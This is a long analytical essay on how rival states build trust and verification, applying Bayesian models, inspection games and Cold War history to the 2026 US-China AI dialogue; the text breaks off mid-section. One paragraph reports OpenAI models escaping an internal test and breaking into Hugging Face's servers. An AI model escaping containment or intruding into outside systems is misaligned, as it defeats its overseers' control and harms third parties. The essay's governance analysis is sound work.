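# How long rival states need to build trust and verification, and whether AI can shorten it

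## What trust and verification mean between rival states

Rival states sometimes agree to limit the weapons or technologies they might use against each other. No court or police force can enforce such an agreement, so each government that signs runs the risk that the other side will cheat and that it will find out too late. Governments manage this risk partly by judging whether the other side will comply (trust) and partly by checking what it does (verification). Both developed slowly during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 but did not let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1988. The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have now begun official talks about the dangers of that technology. It has become a practical question whether an agreement between them would also take about 25 years, and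 whether AI tools could shorten that time.

### The basic terms

*Trust* here means one state's estimate of the probability that another will keep an agreement even when it could gain by breaking it. If officials in Washington see a 70 per cent chance that Beijing would honour a cap on AI training that it could gain by exceeding, their trust in that promise is 0.7. The definition excludes friendliness between leaders. It also excludes compliance by a state that had no reason to break its promise, since that gives little evidence of what the state would do if it had one.

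*Verification* means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, measure a country's uranium and compare the results with the country's own records. *Verification capacity* means the people, equipment, access rights and procedures needed for this work. The agency's capacity includes trained inspectors, seals, cameras, laboratories and the legal agreements that oblige states to open their plants.

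States can check some things about their rivals without permission or help by using their own satellites and other remote sensors, which are called *national technical means*. In the 1970s, for example, the United States used satellites to photograph and count Soviet missile silos. These sensors can record only what is detectable from a distance.

A *confidence-building measure* reduces uncertainty without limiting weapons. For example, a government that tells its neighbour weeks ahead about a large troop exercise keeps all its troops, but the neighbour is less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack. Verification also passes information between rivals, but it gives the receiver some way to test that information rather than relying only on what the sender chooses to include.

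### How far checking can stand in for trust

A simple calculation shows how trust and verification replace each other. Suppose that breaking an agreement would pay the rival, so that trust, *p*, is the chance that it complies anyway. Let *B* be what the first state gains if the rival complies, *L* what it loses from a violation that it never notices, and *C* the smaller loss from a violation that it catches in time to respond. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that verification reveals a violation that has taken place. The average loss from a violation is then

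*E* = *d* × *C* + (1 − *d*) × *L*

and the agreement is worth signing only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*. Rearranged, the trust required is

*p* > *E* / (*B* + *E*).

If *B* = 1, *C* = 1 and *L* = 9, an unnoticed violation does nine times the harm of one caught early. With no checking, the state needs trust above 0.90. A detection probability of 0.5 lowers that threshold only to 0.83, and a probability of 0.9 lowers it to 0.64. Even perfect detection leaves it at 0.50, because a violation does some damage before anyone can respond. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. As long as a detected violation still does harm, checking reduces the trust required but never to zero.

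Checking also changes the rival's incentives. If the rival would gain *G* from an undetected violation and suffer a penalty *S* when caught, it benefits from breaking the agreement only while the chance of detection, *d*, is below *G* / (*G* + *S*). Above that level the rival has no reason to cheat, and the first state does not have to rely on its good faith. The first state must, however, estimate *G* and *S* as the rival sees them, and the rival must believe that detection would bring a penalty. Both depend on what the rival thinks, which sensors cannot measure directly.

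Detecting a possible violation does not settle whether one occurred, because people can interpret the same evidence differently. Imagine a monitoring system that catches 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where the rival has complied. An official who thought beforehand that the chance of a violation was 5 per cent should, after an alarm, put it at about 49 per cent. A colleague who started at 50 per cent should now be about 95 per cent sure. Both reason correctly, yet they will give their government opposite advice. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow a radar of that kind. Moscow said it was a station for tracking objects in space, and the two governments did not agree that it broke the treaty until Moscow conceded the violation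 in 1989.

### Three different uses of time

When people say that trust takes decades, they usually run together three processes that need time for different reasons.

A state learns what a rival intends mostly by watching how it behaves when it could gain by cheating, and those occasions don't arise on a schedule. Talks also help, but they provide a narrower kind of knowledge. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' argument that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight concerns what China can do and what worries it, and bears only indirectly on whether China would keep a promise once doing so put it at a disadvantage.

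Verification requires engineers to design and test equipment, diplomats to negotiate access, and an inspectorate to recruit and train staff. None of this depends on a good opinion of the rival, and much of it can begin before there is a treaty. Researchers have proposed devices and procedures for checking how a country uses its AI chips, but most of them still need development.

The remaining process is gaining experience with those means. Inspectors learn what a normal site looks like and how often their instruments give misleading readings, and officials learn who answers a call and how quickly. Without this practice, equipment can fail when it is needed. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) calls the record of direct lines between the two countries patchy. It recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in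 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident.

Rival states can also lose the experience they gain from talks. The US and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials. A second round might have corrected this mismatch. But according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, and the next attempt had to start with new people. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a separate statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that statement did outlast the meeting.

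The distinction matters for any estimate drawn from history. The 25 years between the hotline and the missile-base inspections included all three processes and long periods when neither government was seeking an inspection agreement. An invention that halved the time needed to build monitoring equipment would therefore not halve the 25 years.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short joint statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly do AI research themselves. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The employees argue that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control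 the resulting systems, so governments and industry may need the option to slow down. But each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

The signatories include leaders of the companies in the race: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. One version of the list had 1,171 names, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave the higher figure on 29 July, the day after publication.

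The statement's signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause, only the ability to have one later. The statement does not use the word "verification", but its argument depends on it, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have done the same. Nolan reported that, according to experts, the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification is harder between countries because they have no common government to do it. If the signatories are right about how near automated research is, the verification tools would have to be ready in far less time than the Cold War powers took.

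### The American and Chinese steps of autumn 2026

In May of the same year, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI. The two countries had by then gone more than two years without one (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Relations over AI later worsened in one respect. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

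The talks went ahead anyway. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent announced the dialogue and said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

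Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the formal agreement. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of both. The two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November 2026". The White House version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version calls it "AI". The White House asserted that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News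 reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Most of the channel's details were still missing. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, an account of China's state broadcaster, listed what the next round would have to settle: which situations count as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how fast, and what follows if it doesn't. By mid-November the public had no answers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after one. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on advanced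 systems before their release, which China's public summary did not mention.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific safety mechanism. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview the next day in which Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of that agreement is uncertain, because Bessent referred to "any military decisions"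 at one point and only a "major military operation" at another.

The mood at Shenzhen was warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Trust as defined above would have to show in decisions like this one, and Washington was still acting on the assumption that China would use any advantage it got.

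On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the November exchange as scheduled for that month. No report found so far confirms that the exchange took place or describes what it produced, though it may have taken place in the last days of the month.

Analysts disagree about how much trust these steps require at the outset. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that an incident channel needs no prior strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable. The calculation above suggests why both can be right. A false or missing alert leaves a government little worse off than it would be without the channel, so *L* is small and little trust is needed. Under a limit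 on AI development, a state that complied while its rival cheated could fall behind permanently, so the limit would require far more trust unless detection were very good.

None of the published terms provides for verification. The dialogue is for exchanging views. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore described the channel as a confidence-building measure, and it carries only what the sender chooses to report. If the two governments penalized failure to report, as Yuyuan Tantian suggested, they would need a way to discover unreported incidents. The Shenzhen understanding would be even harder to check, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike, and the command systems that could show it are among those a military guards most closely.

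Even an honest government would sometimes have nothing to send, because companies run the systems in which incidents begin. Lim and Kok noted that the private sector has no part in the proposed arrangement. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. During those days, Washington could not have told Beijing whose models were responsible, because OpenAI did not yet know.

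## How fast a record of compliance can change a rival's mind

The United States and China are starting their AI talks with little trust. Each can come to trust the other more by watching whether it keeps its promises. How long that takes depends mainly on how often the other side has a reason to cheat. This can be shown with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

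### Learning from a clean record

Suppose that a rival is one of two types. A reliable rival keeps an agreement even when it could gain by breaking it, while an opportunist breaks it whenever it would gain by doing so. The observing state does not know which type it faces, and it gives the reliable type a probability *p*, which is its trust as defined above. An opportunist still complies in periods when it has nothing to gain from cheating, so it complies in any one period with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.9, the opportunist has a reason to cheat in one period out of ten. Assume for now that the observing state sees every violation.

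Take *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, and imagine 1,000 rivals that fit this description, 200 of them reliable and 800 opportunist. After one period all 200 reliable rivals have clean records, and so do 400 of the opportunists. A rival with a clean record is therefore reliable with probability 200/600, or 0.33. After two periods 200 opportunists still look clean and the probability is 0.50. After three periods 100 do, and it is 0.67. Each period removes the same share of the remaining opportunists, so after *n* clean periods

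trust = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*ⁿ).

Suppose the observer wants to reach a 0.95 probability that the rival is reliable. The odds must then rise from 1:4 to 19:1, a 76-fold increase. Each clean period multiplies the odds by 1/*q*, so the observer needs 2 clean periods if *q* is 0.1, 7 if *q* is 0.5, and 42 if *q* is 0.9.

The observer's starting level of trust affects the wait much less than how rarely the rival is tempted. Starting at 0.05 instead of 0.2 lengthens the wait by about a third, from 42 periods to 56 when *q* is 0.9 and from 7 to 9 when *q* is 0.5. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes temptation rarer, makes the wait about six times as long.

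If a period is a year, 42 periods is longer than most political careers. Counting in months does not shorten the wait. A rival that has a reason to cheat about once in ten years has one in less than 1% of months, so *q* rises to 0.991 and the observer needs 494 months of compliance, or about 41 years.

Trust falls faster than it grows in this model. A single observed violation takes it to zero, because a reliable rival never cheats in the model. Real governments sometimes break agreements by accident or through a subordinate's mistake, and instruments raise false alarms, so a sensible observer would cut its trust sharply but not to zero.

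### What better monitoring adds

Observers miss some violations. If the detection probability is *d*, an opportunist looks clean either because it complied or because it cheated and escaped notice. The chance of this in one period is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *d*),

and this number takes the place of *q* in the formula for trust. The table gives the number of clean periods that an observer needs to go from 0.2 to 0.95.

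| Opportunist's chance of complying in a period (*q*) | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85 | 46 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Improving monitoring from poor to good saves a lot of time, but perfecting it after that saves little. A detection probability of 0.9 is a realistic goal in at least one field. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling standards set a target of about 0.9 for the probability of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material.

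No monitoring system can shorten the wait below the figures in the right-hand column. When temptation is rare, the record has to be long enough that an opportunist would have been caught about four times on average. Better sensors catch a larger share of violations, but they do not make the rival want to cheat more often. Even with perfect monitoring, a country whose rival has a reason to cheat one year in ten would wait 42 years.

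Better detection, however, both builds trust faster and lowers the level of trust that an agreement requires. In the previous section's example, the state needed trust above 0.83 when *d* was 0.5 and above 0.64 when it was 0.9. Starting from 0.2, with *q* at 0.5, it would reach the first level after 11 clean periods and the second after 4. Most of the time that monitoring can save comes from this combination, because a state with good monitoring does not have to wait until it is 95 per cent sure.

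All of this assumes that every violation has the same chance of being seen. A blind spot is worse than a sensor that is weak everywhere, because a clean record cannot rule out cheating there. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an opportunist does all its cheating at a site the observer never looks at. Trust that began at 0.2 can then never rise above 0.71, however many clean periods go by. For trust to reach 0.95, the observer would first have to reduce that chance to about 1.3 per cent. This problem arises with AI because, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, inspectors could not rule out hidden computing clusters with full confidence.

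### When many checks count as one

The formula multiplies by *q* once for each period, which is correct only if the periods are independent tests. Fifty inspections in a week when the rival had no reason to cheat are not independent tests, because the rival would have passed all fifty whichever type it was.

Engineers who certify safety software have the same difficulty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask how confident an assessor should be in a program that has passed all *n* of its tests. They use two quantities: *x*, the chance that the program fails a given test, and *λ*, the chance that it fails a test if it failed the previous one. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent and the program passes them all with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If *λ* is 1, every test repeats the previous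 result, and the probability of passing them all is 1 − *x*, however many there are.

If the observer suspects an opportunist that visibly cheats on half of all checks, rather than a faulty program, 7 independent clean checks still raise its trust from 0.2 to 0.95. If *λ* is 0.9, so that both cheating and good behaviour come in long runs, the same rise takes 36 clean checks. If *λ* is 1, the first clean check raises trust to 0.33 and later ones don't change it.

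Salako and Zhao applied their method to the protection system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that the assumption makes little or no difference in some cases but has too large an effect to ignore in others. It also reports that a system with no failures can sometimes earn less confidence than one that has had a few. A similar doubt applies to treaties. An inspectorate that has never found a breach may be watching an honest state, or it may be unable to detect breaches, whereas one that has caught and resolved some minor breaches has at least shown that it can detect them.

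Frequent checks still help by raising *d* for that week. If each visit independently has a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation in progress, 22 visits bring the chance above 0.9. But to add independent evidence about the rival's intentions, an observer needs occasions that differ in what might make the rival cheat, such as a military crisis, a change of leader or a technical breakthrough.

### When inspection deters cheating

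So far *q* has been a fixed number. In practice a government decides whether to cheat based partly on the chance of being caught. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe an inspection game as a model of an inspector who checks whether another party obeys agreed rules that it may have an interest in breaking. The inspector can check only part of what goes on, and the problem differs from looking for random faults in a factory because the other party plans around the checks.

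Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with fare-dodging on public transport. A passenger who doesn't buy a ticket saves the fare if no inspector comes and pays a fine if one does. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, dodging no longer saves money on average once the chance of inspection reaches one in twenty. His treaty model yields the deterrence threshold from the previous section, *G* / (*G* + *S*). If the gain from undetected cheating (*G*) is twice the penalty (*S*), the inspector must have a better than two-thirds chance of detecting cheating to deter it.

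An inspector with only a few visits has to time them so that the other side cannot predict them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best way to do this when the inspected party can count the visits already made. In a game with ten periods and a party that wants to cheat once, suppose the inspector loses 1 for a violation it misses and gains 1 for one it catches. With one visit, the inspector should use it in the first period with probability 1/11, and its expected loss over the whole game is 0.82. With five visits, it should inspect in the first period with probability 0.40, and its expected loss falls to 0.20.

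The inspector does better still if it can publicly commit to a random inspection schedule. Von Stengel shows that in this version of the game, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Commitment matters even more when inspections sometimes produce false alarms. Avenhaus finds that steady compliance is then no longer stable if the inspector is free to choose whether to check. If the other party always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop checking and the other party could then cheat. Compliance returns if the inspector credibly announces how it will carry out its checks and how many false alarms it will accept. This is a reason to write inspection rules into a treaty rather than leave them to each year's officials.

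If inspections are good enough to make an opportunist comply in every period, *q* and *q*ⁿ are both 1, and trust stays at *p* however long the record grows. A government could inspect a rival for 20 years, find nothing wrong, and have no better idea of what the rival would do once the inspections stopped. The inspections might still be worthwhile, because the government would not need trust while they lasted. But it should not treat the 20-year record as a reason to relax them.

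### Records that go stale

The same reasoning applies to promises that are easy to keep. An opportunist that would break a minor agreement in only one period out of a hundred would have to behave well for 431 periods before an observer raised the probability that it was trustworthy from 0.2 to 0.95. Even then, the observer would have learned only about its conduct under minor agreements. An opportunist might keep them all so that it would be believed when something valuable came within reach. This is one reason rivals look for costly signals and raise the stakes in steps.

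Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that it is mostly wrong to think a state has a single reputation, so that a broken promise anywhere reduces trust in it everywhere. Many scholars of international relations have taken that more hopeful view, which implies that Washington and Beijing could build up trust on easy subjects and use it on hard ones. Downs and Jones point out that a state often keeps some of its agreements much more reliably than others, and that it would be irrational for other governments to ignore this. They argue that a violation should change opinions only about agreements that the violator values no more than the one it broke, and that become harder or easier to keep for the same or similar reasons. A state that abandons a treaty it values highly will probably abandon lesser ones under the same pressure, but a state that drops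 a minor treaty may well keep a major one.

They make an exception for new states and for governments that seem to break sharply with their country's past. Other states have little history to judge these governments by, so they may draw broad conclusions from a single act. They compare this to hiring a teenager who says he can build a website and then finding that he can't. If he has just moved to the neighbourhood, you may also decide not to let him look after your house. If you have known him for years, you conclude only that he is bad at building websites. The United States and China have a long history with each other, so the exception probably doesn't apply to them.

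Downs and Jones are mainly concerned with violations, but compliance with one agreement should be just as limited a guide to how a state will treat others. It shows that the state thought the agreement was worth what it had to give up at the time, but not whether it would comply if it had to give up ten times as much. Prompt reports through the new US-China incident channel might embarrass a government, whereas keeping to a limit on AI training could lose it the lead in a technology that it believes will decide its security. Years of prompt reports would be good evidence that the channel worked, but weak evidence that either government would keep to such a limit.

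A record can also lose its value when power shifts. Suppose the penalty for being caught cheating is twice the gain, so a rival has no reason to cheat if the probability of detection is above one-third. Monitoring catches half of all violations, and the rival complies for ten years. Then a technical advance quadruples the gain from cheating while the penalty stays the same. The threshold rises to two-thirds, so monitoring that catches half of violations no longer deters an opportunist. Both types of rival would have behaved identically during the ten years, so the observer should return to its initial level of trust.

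Governments themselves change as well. Let *s* be the chance in each period that a reliable rival turns into an opportunist, for example because a new leadership takes over, and suppose that no opportunist ever reforms. Each clean period then raises trust a little and the possibility of a change lowers it again. An observer who starts out doubtful will never carry into the next period a level of trust above

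1 − *s* / ((1 − *q*) × *d*).

If *s* is 2 per cent a year and an opportunist would be caught cheating in one year out of ten, the ceiling is 0.80. Under these assumptions, confidence never reaches 0.95, because old evidence goes out of date as fast as new evidence comes in. A ceiling of 0.95 would require *s* to be no higher than half a per cent a year, or one such change in 200 years. More frequent tests or better detection would also raise the ceiling, but waiting longer would not.

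### Why faster information can weaken cooperation

Two governments can also cooperate without learning each other's type. Each may comply simply because it expects the other to stop cooperating if there is evidence of cheating. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that quicker reporting can make this kind of cooperation harder.

One paper models two partners who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to take a private advantage. Neither can see what the other does, but both see public signals that arrive at random moments, at a rate that depends on how the partners behave. The paper compares three changes: a lower interest rate, which means the partners care more about the future; shorter periods, which let each partner change its behaviour more often; and a shorter delay before the partners receive the signals that have built up.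 If the partners could observe each other perfectly, all three would have the same effect. When they cannot, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

The problem with short periods is easiest to see when the signals are good news. Suppose two partners produce a visible success once a year on average if both are honest, and half as often if one is secretly cheating. A year without a success has a probability of 37 per cent if both are honest and 61 per cent if one is cheating, so it is some evidence of cheating. For a single day the probabilities are 99.7 and 99.9 per cent, so a day without a success is almost no evidence. Partners who reconsidered every day would have to punish each other for days without a success or not punish at all, and if they punished, even honest partners would fall out within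 a week.

By contrast, if alarms come twice as often when somebody cheats, each one doubles the odds that somebody is cheating, however short the period. Cooperation can survive on alarms, but honest partners set them off too and then punish each other for nothing. Delay reduces these losses. Suppose the chance of an alarm, independently each month, is 10 per cent if both sides comply and 20 per cent if one cheats, and that a cheat gains 1 unit a month. If the partners respond to every alarm, the cheat has to lose 10 units from each response to be deterred, since cheating adds only ten percentage points to the chance of an alarm. Honest partners face that response in one month out of ten, so they lose 1 unit a month on average.

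A neutral office could instead seal the readings for three months, with the partners responding only if all three months had an alarm. If the partners are honest, the chance of this is 0.1 per cent, and one month of cheating raises it to 0.2 per cent. The response must now inflict a loss of 1,000 units, but honest partners face it so rarely that they lose an average of 1 unit every three months, a third of what they lost before. The readings must stay sealed because, if the partners saw each one as it arrived, one month without an alarm would rule out punishment for that quarter and both could cheat freely for the rest of it. The scheme also requires them to value future cooperation at 1,000 times the gain from a month's cheating, so the result depends on a low interest rate.

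More recent work puts the relation between patience and monitoring into a single formula. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any stable arrangement of this kind, a party's average gain from a given way of cheating can be no larger than

√( *δ* / (1 − *δ*) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

Here *δ* is the weight a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Detectability measures how far cheating changes the pattern of signals, and the variance is that of the party's own payoffs while the arrangement is running. The limit holds for both public and private signals, even if a neutral mediator collects all of them. Because of the square root, making cheating four times as detectable at most doubles the temptation that an agreement can withstand. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that patience matters relative to the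 flow of information rather than to calendar time. AI tools would therefore help if they drew more evidence from each month of monitoring, but sending the same evidence sooner might not help.

Delay is harder to justify where weapons are concerned. The partners in the model of Pearce and colleagues lose nothing extra by learning late, but a state whose rival is building a bomb may lose everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore aims to deter diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection", a phrase Avenhaus and Krieger quote from its 1972 rules. An AI agreement could need both immediate and delayed reporting. A large undeclared training run would call for an immediate report, because a response three months later might be useless. Small discrepancies in chip counts or power readings, which honest operators would also produce, are better suited to a periodic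 review in which neither side reacts to any one discrepancy on its own.

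## Costly concessions and small first steps

A state that waits for its rival to face temptation may wait for decades. It can learn faster if both states create the temptation on purpose. One state can make a concession that an opportunist would not make. Or both can begin with an agreement so small that a betrayal does little harm, and raise the stakes as long as neither cheats.

### A concession that an opportunist would not make

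A *costly signal* is an act that a hostile state would find too expensive or risky to imitate. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models how rivals can reassure each other with such signals, and Kydd extended the work in a 2005 book. Each state in the model is either reliable or an opportunist, and neither knows the other's type. Kydd's reliable state would rather return the other's cooperation than exploit it. Unlike the reliable state of the previous section, it refuses to cooperate if it thinks the other will probably take advantage.

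Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restate the model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a state | If it is reliable | If it is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

If the two states meet only once, a reliable state cooperates when its trust, *p*, is at least one-half. Below that level, two reliable states will refuse to cooperate, although both would gain from it. Kydd adds an earlier round with the same payoffs multiplied by *a*, the size of the first step relative to the main one. The first step works as a signal if reliable states take it and opportunists do not. Each state can then make its cooperation in the main round conditional on the other's cooperation in the first.

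An opportunist that imitates a reliable state pays *a* for the disguise. Against a reliable partner it gets *a* when it could have had 2*a*, and against another opportunist it loses *a*. In return it has a chance *p* of exploiting a reliable partner in the main round, which is worth 2. It will therefore not bother to imitate if *a* is at least 2*p*. A reliable state has the same 2*p* to look forward to, but the first step costs it less. With probability *p* it meets a reliable partner and is better off by *a* for having cooperated, and with probability 1 − *p* it loses *a*. Its average cost is *a*(1 − 2*p*). When trust is below one-half, the signal works if

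2*p* ≤ *a* ≤ 2*p* / (1 − 2*p*).

With trust at 0.2, the first step must be between 0.40 and 0.67 times as important as the main one. A first step of 0.2 would be so small that opportunists would take it too, and a first step of 1 would be so risky that reliable states would refuse. With a first step of 0.5, a reliable state expects 0.2 from taking it and 0.1 from refusing, while an opportunist expects 0.1 from taking it and 0.2 from refusing. Only reliable states therefore take the step, so one exchange raises trust from 0.2 to 1. The passive observer of the previous section could need dozens of clean periods to reach 0.95.

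The signal works because trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This difference is Kydd's central condition for reassurance. Kydd concluded in the book that trustworthy states can always find a suitable signal, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

The formula shows how hard that could be in practice. At trust of 0.1, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the main one, and at trust of 0.01, between 2.00 and 2.04 per cent. No government can measure the importance of a concession that finely, or know exactly how much its rival trusts it. This range can also vanish if an opportunist has more to gain. Suppose it gained 6 instead of 2 by exploiting the other side, with everything else unchanged. At trust of 0.2, the smallest step it would not imitate would then be 0.67, which is also the largest a reliable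 state would risk. Governments that expect a lead in AI to settle their rivalry would assume that an opportunist had at least that much to gain.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played it for money at Purdue University. The computer told each player the chance (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that the other had a reliable state's payoffs. It also varied the size of the first step. As the model predicts, pairs of reliable players cooperated most in the main round after a medium-sized first step. The signals also became more informative as they grew costlier. Of the cooperative moves, reliable players made fewer than 60 per cent when the first step was a fifth as important as the main one, and nearly 85 per cent when it was twice as important.

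But players cooperated far less than Kydd's model predicts. When initial trust was one-third, pairs of reliable players failed to cooperate in the main round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after medium-sized first steps. Low trust prevented reassurance in the laboratory, which it should not do in the model. This happened even though the experiment made cooperation easier by telling players the exact payoffs and odds and letting them see every move.

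### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev took charge of the Soviet Union in March 1985, when American leaders expected Moscow to break any agreement it could. Kydd compared Gorbachev's initiatives with what American politicians, analysts and newspaper editorials concluded about Soviet motives. Walsh (2007) recounts in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* that Gorbachev's 1985 proposals had little effect. Gorbachev suggested that both sides stop testing nuclear weapons and deploying intermediate-range missiles, which an expansionist leader could have suggested at little risk.

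Four later steps did change American minds. Gorbachev accepted the "zero option", an American demand that both countries give up their intermediate-range missiles. He also withdrew the Soviet army from Afghanistan, cut conventional forces without asking for anything in return, and let anti-Communist revolutions succeed in eastern Europe. Each step gave up something an expansionist state would have needed: missiles aimed at western Europe, a client government, the means of a rapid attack, and obedient allies. Kydd found that trust rose among Americans of almost every political view, from the liberal left to conservatives such as President Ronald Reagan.

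The change was fast by the standards of the previous section. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty in December 1987, 33 months after Gorbachev took office, and its inspections let Americans confirm that he was carrying it out. In May 1988 Reagan stood in Red Square and said he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in another era. That was more than a year before the eastern European governments fell in the autumn of 1989. Most of the change in American beliefs therefore happened within about two years of the first of the four steps.

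Changed beliefs did not always change policy. The United States agreed to reshape NATO to reassure Moscow, but it offered little economic aid, which Walsh thinks arguably mattered more to Moscow and the new governments in eastern Europe. A single actor that had decided to trust Gorbachev should have been equally willing to do both. Walsh attributes the difference to the number of people who could block a decision. President George H. W. Bush and the Democratic majority in Congress wanted much the same political settlement, but the Democrats also wanted to give more economic aid, and Bush was able to stop them. A series of costly signals can bring hawks and doves to similar beliefs about a rival, but it does not change who at home will pay for the response. Even if a Chinese concession convinced every American official, companies or members of Congress that would lose from the American response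 might still oppose it.

### Was it trust or weakness?

A rival explanation puts much less weight on signals and attributes Gorbachev's concessions to Soviet weakness. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) sets out this explanation before arguing against it. On this view, the Soviet economy could not support another arms race, so Gorbachev needed good relations with the rich Western countries. When East Germany collapsed, Moscow could have stopped German unification only by risking war. It accepted a united Germany inside NATO, and in return it got a declaration of friendship from the alliance, minor cuts in German forces and too little money to rescue its economy.

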